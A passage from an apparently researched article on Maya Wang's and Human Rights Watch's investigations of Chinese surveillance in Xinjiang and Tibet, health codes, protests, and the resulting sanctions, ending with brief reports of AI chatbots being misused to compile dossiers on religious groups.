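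The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication". In 2022 a foreign ministry spokesman said "anti-China forces" were behind the police files, and the embassy in Washington defended the government's "deradicalization measures" as effective. Between the two leaks, Wang discussed the Aksu List and said the government should shut down the IJOP, delete its data and release everyone it had arbitrarily detained.

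### The phone searches in Urumqi

Police in Xinjiang also used file hashes to search phones for particular files. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents. Identical copies of a video have the same hash, but trimming or compressing a copy changes it. An app can hash every file on a phone and compare the results with a list, without interpreting what the files contain. The method is automatic and requires no artificial intelligence, though someone has to decide which files go on the list.

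Human Rights Watch found such a list in a 52-gigabyte Urumqi police database leaked to The Intercept in 2019. The list had about 50,000 entries for videos, images and recordings that police considered "violent and terrorist". Human Rights Watch published its findings in May 2023, again with Wang as spokesperson. Two apps used the list: Jingwang Weishi, which police made Urumqi residents install, and Fengcai, which police put on travellers' phones at border crossings. In Radio Free Asia's *Rights group says Xinjiang phone search program targets Uyghurs* (2023), Wang said the apps also searched for other information.

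This leak was easier to authenticate than the Aksu List. The Open Technology Fund had reverse-engineered Jingwang Weishi in 2018, and The New York Times had reverse-engineered Fengcai in 2019, extracting 73,314 file hashes from it. All but 29 of the files on the leaked list were also in the newspaper's set. The newspaper's set is larger, which suggests that police added more than 21,000 files in about a year.

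Another table in the database apparently held nine months of Jingwang Weishi results from 2017 and 2018. The app had searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times, in a city of 3.5 million people. It found just over 1,000 different files from the list, on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860. Some people may have deleted risky files by then, and the method misses altered copies.

Human Rights Watch sorted the results in two ways, which give very different pictures:

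| Type of material | Share of about 1,000 matched files | Share of about 1,400 flagged phones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Overtly political | Not given | 6% |
| Unidentified | 28% | 48% |

The first column counts each file once, however many phones had it. The second counts phones, and its figures add up to more than 100 per cent because one phone could hold several kinds of material. The Quran has 114 chapters, so someone who kept a separate recording of each would add 114 files to the first count but only one phone to the second. A single gruesome video shared by hundreds of people would add one file to the first count and hundreds of phones to the second. About 570 religious files turned up on about 170 phones, and about 90 violent files on nearly 600.

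The count of files is good evidence that the police list was far too broad, since the list included readings of every chapter of the Quran. Wang's statement that merely storing the Quran "may trigger a police interrogation" is consistent with this. But more than three times as many phones held violent or gruesome material as held common religious material, so it would be wrong to conclude that most of the flagged residents had only religious recordings.

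Even that does not make their owners dangerous, because the violent material included beheadings by Mexican drug cartels, and only about 56 phones, or one in 21,000 of those searched, held calls for violence. Human Rights Watch also had to classify the files from their names and the police's labels. It could not identify the contents of any files on 48 per cent of phones, so the true share with religious material could be as high as 60 per cent.

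The search results do not show what police did to the 1,400 owners. Some people in Xinjiang did go to prison over such files. In 2018 a Uyghur told Human Rights Watch about a fellow detainee, aged 60, who received a six-year sentence for sending his daughter a recording of an Islamic teaching. The daughter received three years for passing it to a friend.

### A second IJOP, and Tibet

By 2019 officials were using IJOP data not only for detention but also to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief and, in Turpan, to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. Some evidence suggests the system also spread to Ningxia, the region with China's highest concentration of Hui, a non-Turkic Muslim people. According to a procurement document from January 2020, CETC built an IJOP in Yinchuan, the region's capital, for nearly US$43 million.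 Human Rights Watch called this evidence preliminary and did not know how police were using the system.

In Tibet, the evidence concerns data collected by hand. In September 2022, Human Rights Watch identified reports of DNA collection drives in 14 places across all seven prefecture-level areas of the Tibet Autonomous Region. In Chamdo, one of these areas, 3,737 police officers had gathered data from at least 524,500 people, 69 per cent of the population, under orders not to miss a single household. Police reported that the exercise led to the arrest of 26 fugitives, about one for every 20,000 people whose data they gathered. Elsewhere, police took blood from children in kindergartens. None of the reports mentioned any way to refuse. Sophie Richardson, not Wang, spoke for the organisation on these findings.

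In a separate study, *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region from 2016–2022*, Dirks (2022) reached a similar conclusion from 100 public sources. The study dated the start of the programme to June 2016, whereas Human Rights Watch thought police had concentrated on particular groups until 2019. According to the International Campaign for Tibet, the study estimated that police had taken between 920,000 and 1.2 million samples, equivalent to a quarter to a third of the region's population.

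Human Rights Watch (2025) counted more than 60 reported arrests in Tibetan areas since 2021 over phone and internet use. Most of the reports came from Tibetan exile media. Police had arrested one man for setting up a WeChat group to celebrate the birthdays of 80-year-old monks. Speaking about the phone searches in these areas, Wang said that Tibetans' phones had "effectively become government tracking devices".

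Many of these searches were manual. A villager in Nagchu said leaders told everyone to gather in the village centre so police could look through their phones. Police at checkpoints also used devices that extract a phone's data. An officer scrolling through photographs can recognise any picture of the Dalai Lama, even one that is not on any hash list, but cannot search a million phones. Police also made Tibetans install a national anti-fraud app. The research network Turquoise Roof found that the app could read messages, call records and browser history, but its analysis did not establish how often police used the app to find someone to arrest.

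### Health codes

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people across China had to show a coloured code from a phone app to enter shops, trains and housing compounds. Green let them in, while yellow or red meant quarantine. In an April 2020 essay for The Diplomat, which Human Rights Watch also posted, Wang wrote that the app shared users' locations with the police. She objected that people could not tell how their colours were assigned. In Zhejiang province, one criterion for a red code was "belonging to groups relevant to the epidemic".

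Two years later, officials in Henan province used the code to stop a protest. In *China's bank run victims planned to protest*, Gan described how people who had lost access to their savings travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in June 2022, and their green codes turned red on arrival. One depositor in another province scanned a photograph of a Zhengzhou code, and his own code also turned red. When he scanned it with his wife's phone, her code stayed green. Staff at a government hotline told him the database had an error. Wang said at the time that it was hard to know whether local governments could tamper with the system.

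Zhengzhou's own disciplinary body soon found that officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 people, the South China Morning Post reported. Of these, 446 had reached the city or tried to enter it, and 871 had scanned its codes from elsewhere. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reported penalties for five officials, one of whom lost his post. Officials had chosen the targets, and the automated system then kept them off trains and out of public places.

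Officials could also change a code back to green. In March 2022 the human rights lawyer Wang Yu got a yellow code the day after arriving in the city of Datong. She argued for hours and submitted three negative tests before an official on the phone offered to change it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s COVID health apps being used for social and political control* (2022). The code turned green ten minutes later. She suspected political motives but could not prove them. The depositors in Zhengzhou fared better because their complaints spread online and even Hu Xijin, a former editor of a nationalist state newspaper, criticised the practice, a kind of protection that nobody flagged by the IJOP had.

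### The protesters of 2022

In November 2022 a fire in a locked-down apartment building in Urumqi killed at least ten people. Thousands then protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, many holding blank sheets of paper as a symbol of censorship. Zhang, a protester, wore a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket to lose the plainclothes officers he thought were following him. Police called him the next day to say they had detected his phone near the protest, and twenty minutes later they were at his door, according to a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald carried. Another man said police told him that facial recognition had identified him. Police also relied on informants.

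Police methods seem to have varied by city. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who advised protesters, told AFP, in a report carried by Space War, that police in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou seemed to have used "very high-tech methods". Much of this evidence comes from officers who wanted to frighten people and might have exaggerated what the cameras can do. Zhang's account is more convincing because he had not told the police where he lived.

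Once police had a name, the work was mostly manual. They telephoned people, visited their homes and made them promise not to protest again. They also apparently swiped through people's phones by hand, as Human Rights Watch noted in its 2023 phone-search findings, for which Maya Wang was the spokesperson. Yaqiu Wang, a different researcher, spoke for the organisation about the detained protesters in Human Rights Watch (2023). Police released some of them within days and others after months. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch, they were still holding Kamile Wayit, a 19-year-old Uyghur student who had shared a video of the protests, on a charge of "promoting extremism".

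### The situation in 2025 and 2026

All the leaked Xinjiang records date from 2019 or earlier, so they cannot show how the IJOP works today. The system helped the authorities detain people, and Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) estimates that several hundred thousand Uyghurs remain unjustly imprisoned. Since 2022 the government has let some Uyghurs living abroad visit Xinjiang, but has required them to take part in propaganda activities. In Tibet, the authorities responded to the Dalai Lama's 90th birthday in July 2025 with a security crackdown.

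Elsewhere in China, the government has looked for new ways to connect people's records. In July 2024 it proposed a national digital identity card that was officially voluntary. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025) warned that the card would make it easier to track people online and offline. In September 2026 Hong Kong announced plans for an AI-powered "City Brain", according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

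## Wang's case for accountability and what came of it

Wang has used her investigations to argue that technology lets the Chinese government run a new kind of authoritarian state, and that foreign companies and governments share the responsibility. She made this argument mainly in essays and interviews between 2018 and 2022.

### From police databases to a form of government

Wang's argument starts with data that people never agreed to hand over. Officials using the IJOP app did not have to tell residents why they wanted their details, and residents had no formal way to find out what the system held about them.

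In *Bonus*, a podcast interview from about 2022 with the Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog group, Wang said the police can imprison people for growing beards and call it fighting crime, because nobody holds them to account for "wildly inaccurate claims". No court, free press or elected legislature could stop this.

Technology makes old methods of control easier to apply and more selective. Under Mao Zedong the state kept people where they were registered to live, but after 1979 a market economy needed workers who could move. In the 2019 app report, Human Rights Watch argued that Xinjiang's checkpoints let the authorities confine the people they distrusted while others travelled to work.

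The government also watches its own officials. *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global* (2021), posted on Human Rights Watch's website, describes an app that quizzed officials on Xi Jinping's ideas and a poverty relief campaign that tracked them by GPS to check that they were doing their work. Wang uses "techno-authoritarianism" to mean a form of rule that uses technology to combine social control with efficiency. Such a government tries to meet people's material needs and keep its bureaucracy responsive without competitive elections or independent courts.

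Wang's *The robots are watching us* (2020) describes how this surveillance affects people. She wrote that we used to fear robots would dominate us, but that humans are themselves becoming "automatons with little freedom to decide what we do". Her example is Yueming Zhou, who was born in Xinjiang, grew up in a Western country and went back one summer to see family. After Zhou used a VPN to sign up for classes on her school's website, police sent her to a political education camp for five months. Afterwards, a trip to the cinema set off an alarm at a checkpoint. It took her two and a half years to get her passport back and leave. Others told Wang that they censored everything about themselves, including their facial expressions.

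The testimony is good evidence that people were afraid, but "automatons" exaggerates how they behaved. Wang's own work describes activists who evaded the police and officials who faked their reports.

### A bumbling police state

Wang had already questioned how efficient the surveillance was in *China's Bumbling Police State* (2018), calling it "more fearsome in theory than in practice". A researcher working for the Chinese police had complained that people speculated about big data far more than they used it. Systems built by different companies did not work together, and people on the court blacklist got around the restrictions by using documents other than their identity cards. In Xinjiang, the home-stay programme used about one official for every 12 Turkic Muslims, and some local officials reported working from early morning until midnight.

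ChinaFile shared these doubts about how well the systems worked, but also found that surveillance in China differed dramatically from surveillance elsewhere in scale and execution.

In the POGO interview, Wang responded to the doubts by saying that police will use such systems whether or not they work. A bad rule can still send someone to a camp. This answers the claim that incompetence makes the surveillance harmless, but it leaves a problem for the 2021 essay, in which "efficiency" often describes what the government hopes for rather than what it has achieved.

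Others think the government has come closer to achieving it. Zhou Fengsuo, who directs the group Human Rights in China, said in Radio Free Asia's *China's homegrown tech boosts global surveillance, social controls* (2025) that the Soviet Union was always somewhat inefficient, whereas China's technology makes "fine-tuned control" possible. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber describes police in command centres who have handed AI more and more of the work officers once did. This shows that police use the tools widely, but it is weaker evidence of how often the tools are right. Wang's 2018 doubts about labour have probably held up less well than her doubts about data quality.

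### Does the equipment carry the politics with it?

In the 2021 essay, Wang argued that Chinese technology brings the government's values with it. Countries from Ecuador to Kyrgyzstan had adopted Chinese surveillance systems. Beijing can pressure the companies that sell this technology, and outsiders cannot easily find out what those companies have agreed to. China gains influence and data in exchange for a promise of control and efficiency. The scale of the trade makes this more worrying. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a summary of an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report that calls China the largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology.

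The argument is strongest for language models. Yaqiu Wang (2026) points out in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that Chinese models have the Communist Party's information controls built in, so anyone who adopts one also gets the controls.

The strongest argument against Wang's case is that a government can buy much the same equipment elsewhere, and that some of the ideas behind Chinese surveillance came from the West. China's Ministry of Public Security took its "intelligence-led policing" from a British model of the 1990s. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) reports that British police recently bought facial recognition technology that Israeli intelligence had used to track Palestinians in Gaza.

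Wang's account of how China built its system also suggests that another country could not reproduce it just by buying cameras. She told POGO that the system took years of groundwork: a national identity number, real-name registration, pooled data and no law that restrained the police.

The case against is stronger for cameras and databases. Cheap equipment still matters in a country where the courts are already weak, because it lets the police do more of what they already wanted to do. But the 2021 essay only names buyers and does not compare how they policed before and after the purchase, which would be needed to show what difference the equipment made.

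### Why she wants the United States to go first

Wang wrote that much of the world saw the technological contest between the United States and China as "little more than evil versus evil". The US government had practised mass surveillance itself, big American companies made their money from their users' data, and Washington and its intelligence allies had pressed companies for ways around encryption. She concluded that the United States could offer a real alternative only if it first reformed its surveillance laws and regulated what its companies do with personal data.

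A later essay posted by Human Rights Watch is more specific, calling on Congress to repeal Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to end bulk data collection. It also points out that restricting TikTok does little for privacy while commercial brokers sell sensitive data on nearly every American.

Wang does not quite treat the United States and China as equals. In the POGO interview, she called American surveillance systems fragmented and said that they operate under much stronger laws, but she worried that a future leader with authoritarian leanings could join them up. In the essay, she asked for reform in the United States and tougher measures against Chinese companies at the same time.

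### The legal test

Wang applies the same test to every government. Surveillance interferes with privacy, so it needs a legitimate aim, such as public safety, and a clear public law behind it. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work, and proportionate to the aim. An independent body must also authorise and oversee it. In her example, police might respond to cigarette theft with a sting operation, but they cannot justify covering a whole city with surveillance devices.

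The test comes from a United Nations treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China signed it in 1998 but never ratified it, so Beijing could argue that the treaty does not bind China. The 2019 report also argued, without relying on the treaty, that much of the surveillance appears to break Chinese law. Under Chinese law, police may search someone's phone only with a warrant and when investigating a specific crime. No Chinese law limits how long a person may stay abroad.

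No independent body authorised or reviewed the IJOP's work, so the system fails the test of oversight however serious the terrorist threat was. People can argue about whether it was necessary or proportionate, because the answer depends on how serious they think the threat was.

In 2021 China passed its Personal Information Protection Law. Wang called it a positive step but said it was meant mainly to rein in internet companies and was unlikely to restrain the police. The law covers state bodies but lets them process data without consent when their legal duties require it, and without notifying people when doing so would interfere with those duties. ARTICLE 19's *What does China's new data protection law mean for users' privacy?* also welcomed some of the protections but concluded that the law suited "a 21st-century police state".

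Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School was more positive. He told Reason that the law gives useful protection to most people in China, who never expect to be part of a police investigation but do expect to live much of their lives online. He is probably right about most people, but Wang is concerned about those the police do investigate, and the law does little for them. According to Global Voices, China's rules on AI since 2022 have likewise imposed duties on companies without limiting the state.

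### What she would ban and what she would regulate

Wang's demands vary with the practice, and some are milder than her language about dystopia might suggest. The table draws on the 2019 report and her essays from 2020 and 2021.

| Practice | Demand |
| --- | --- |
| The IJOP | Shut it down and delete its data |
| Mass DNA collection and indefinite storage, in any country | Stop it |
| Collection and use of biometrics in Xinjiang | Suspend until China has a comprehensive privacy law |
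| Facial recognition | Moratorium until there has been enough debate to decide on limits or a ban (2020); the US should consider banning police use (2021) |
| Identification that combines faces, cards, phones and other data | Allow only in rare circumstances |
| Combining data from different sources | Restrict, for governments and companies |
| Other biometric programmes | Allow if necessary and proportionate, with independent authorisation, public notice, oversight and a way to challenge abuses |

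Only the first two are outright bans. Wang applied the second to the United States as well, objecting to a Justice Department proposal to take DNA from detained immigrants. She thought the evidence on facial recognition was mixed. Scanning crowds for suspects had produced disappointing results, but searching orphanages and online sex advertisements for missing or trafficked children had had some success. In the 2019 report, Human Rights Watch demands an end to one predictive policing system, the IJOP, but does not call for a general ban on predictive policing.

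### Corporate complicity and Thermo Fisher

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding, say companies should check whether their work contributes to abuses, prevent it where they can, and remedy the harm. In the 2021 essay, Wang called for these checks to be mandatory and for the United States to consider sanctions on companies that contribute to mass surveillance in China. The 2019 report also said state-run universities should stay away from the Xinjiang police. In 2014, a Yale geneticist had shared DNA samples with a ministry researcher, which helped the ministry identify Uyghurs by their DNA.

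Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company that sold DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police, is the clearest case of a company changing course. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), Human Rights Watch reported in spring 2017 that China had ordered sequencing equipment, the journal Nature then named Thermo Fisher as a supplier, and the company stopped its sales in Xinjiang in February 2019 after a New York Times investigation.

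In Human Rights Watch's *Thermo Fisher's Necessary, But Insufficient, Step in China* (2019), Sophie Richardson wrote that the organisation, members of Congress and others had been asking Thermo Fisher questions for more than a year without an answer. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China Uses DNA to Track Its People* quotes the company's explanation that the decision fitted its "values, ethics code and policies", and the quoted passages do not credit any critic.

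Human Rights Watch therefore helped start the pressure and kept it up, though the newspaper investigation seems to have been the immediate trigger. Wang's share of the credit is unclear because the 2017 report was unsigned, but she was openly involved later. When the company said in January 2024 that it would also stop selling the technology to police in Tibet, Wang and Moreau (2024) responded with an article demanding that it stop supplying the Chinese government's DNA surveillance.

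### Export controls and sanctions

In May 2019 Human Rights Watch asked governments to put CETC and other companies named in the app report on their export control lists. Five months later the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List. Anyone selling them items covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the department refuses by default for most items. In *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations*, the law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the department had used the list in this way against companies accused of human rights violations.

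The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), gives abuses against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang as the reason but does not mention Human Rights Watch. Of the 28 entities added, 20 were police bodies, including the Xinjiang Police College, and eight were companies. Hikvision was the only one of the four companies named in the report's recommendations to be added. Megvii was also added, four months after Human Rights Watch had corrected its claim about the company. With so little overlap, the department probably did not use the report as its list of targets.

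The sanctions of 9 July 2020 match the report's demands more closely. Human Rights Watch had called in the report for asset freezes and visa bans against Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's Party secretary, and other senior officials. The US Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials* announced a freeze on any US assets held by Chen, three other current or former officials and the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau. In the US State Department's *The United States Imposes Sanctions and Visa Restrictions*, the secretary of state barred Chen, two of the others and their immediate families from entering the country.

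The Treasury statement describes the IJOP and how it led to detention without trial, which Wang had first reported in 2018. It cites only "reports" and "press reporting". It also says that the technology looked exclusively for Uyghurs, based on their appearance, whereas the 2019 report found that the IJOP collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. The Treasury may have confused the IJOP with a separate facial recognition system. Wang's findings had probably reached Treasury officials, at least second-hand, but nothing in the statement shows that her findings caused the sanctions. The Uyghur Human Rights Project had also called for sanctions, starting in 2018, according to its *At last, accountability for human rights crimes against the Uyghur people*.

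It is also unclear how much these measures achieved. The later Human Rights Watch essay called for research into whether Chinese companies had found ways around American restrictions. In August 2026, Human Rights Watch described the past ten years as a "decade of impunity" for crimes against Uyghurs.

### AI ethics and the newer models

In the 2021 essay, Wang argued for legally binding rules on AI and dismissed the OECD's AI principles, which refer to "fairness" and "diversity", as hazy. Her speaker biography for RightsCon, a digital rights conference, credits her with helping to "galvanize international attention". That is plausible, though such biographies are meant to promote the speaker. It is harder to identify a particular AI law that resulted from her work.

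Wang has stayed involved as the technology has changed. Robin, Attrill and colleagues (2025) thank her as an outside reviewer of *The Party's AI*, their Australian Strategic Policy Institute report on China's newer AI systems. In her statement on the 2026 World Report, carried by The Tribune, she discussed repression in general and said foreign governments had largely failed to counter Beijing's threats to the international human rights system.

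The newer models could remove the labour shortage that held back the IJOP. Weber (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, argues that they make repression smarter and cheaper. In May 2026 Human Rights in China described tools that private Chinese companies were developing for the government to profile people in detail and predict their behaviour.

In the best-documented recent case, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that had used Claude since December 2025. Human Rights in China recounts that the operators had Claude write dossiers and "clue reports" on Catholic cardinals in Asia, Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan groups and Falun Gong practitioners. They gathered people's birth dates and social media accounts, and floor plans of religious buildings. OpenAI had earlier reported that someone linked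 to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents. Export controls on cameras and chips would not have stopped either case, because both involved American models that were already available.
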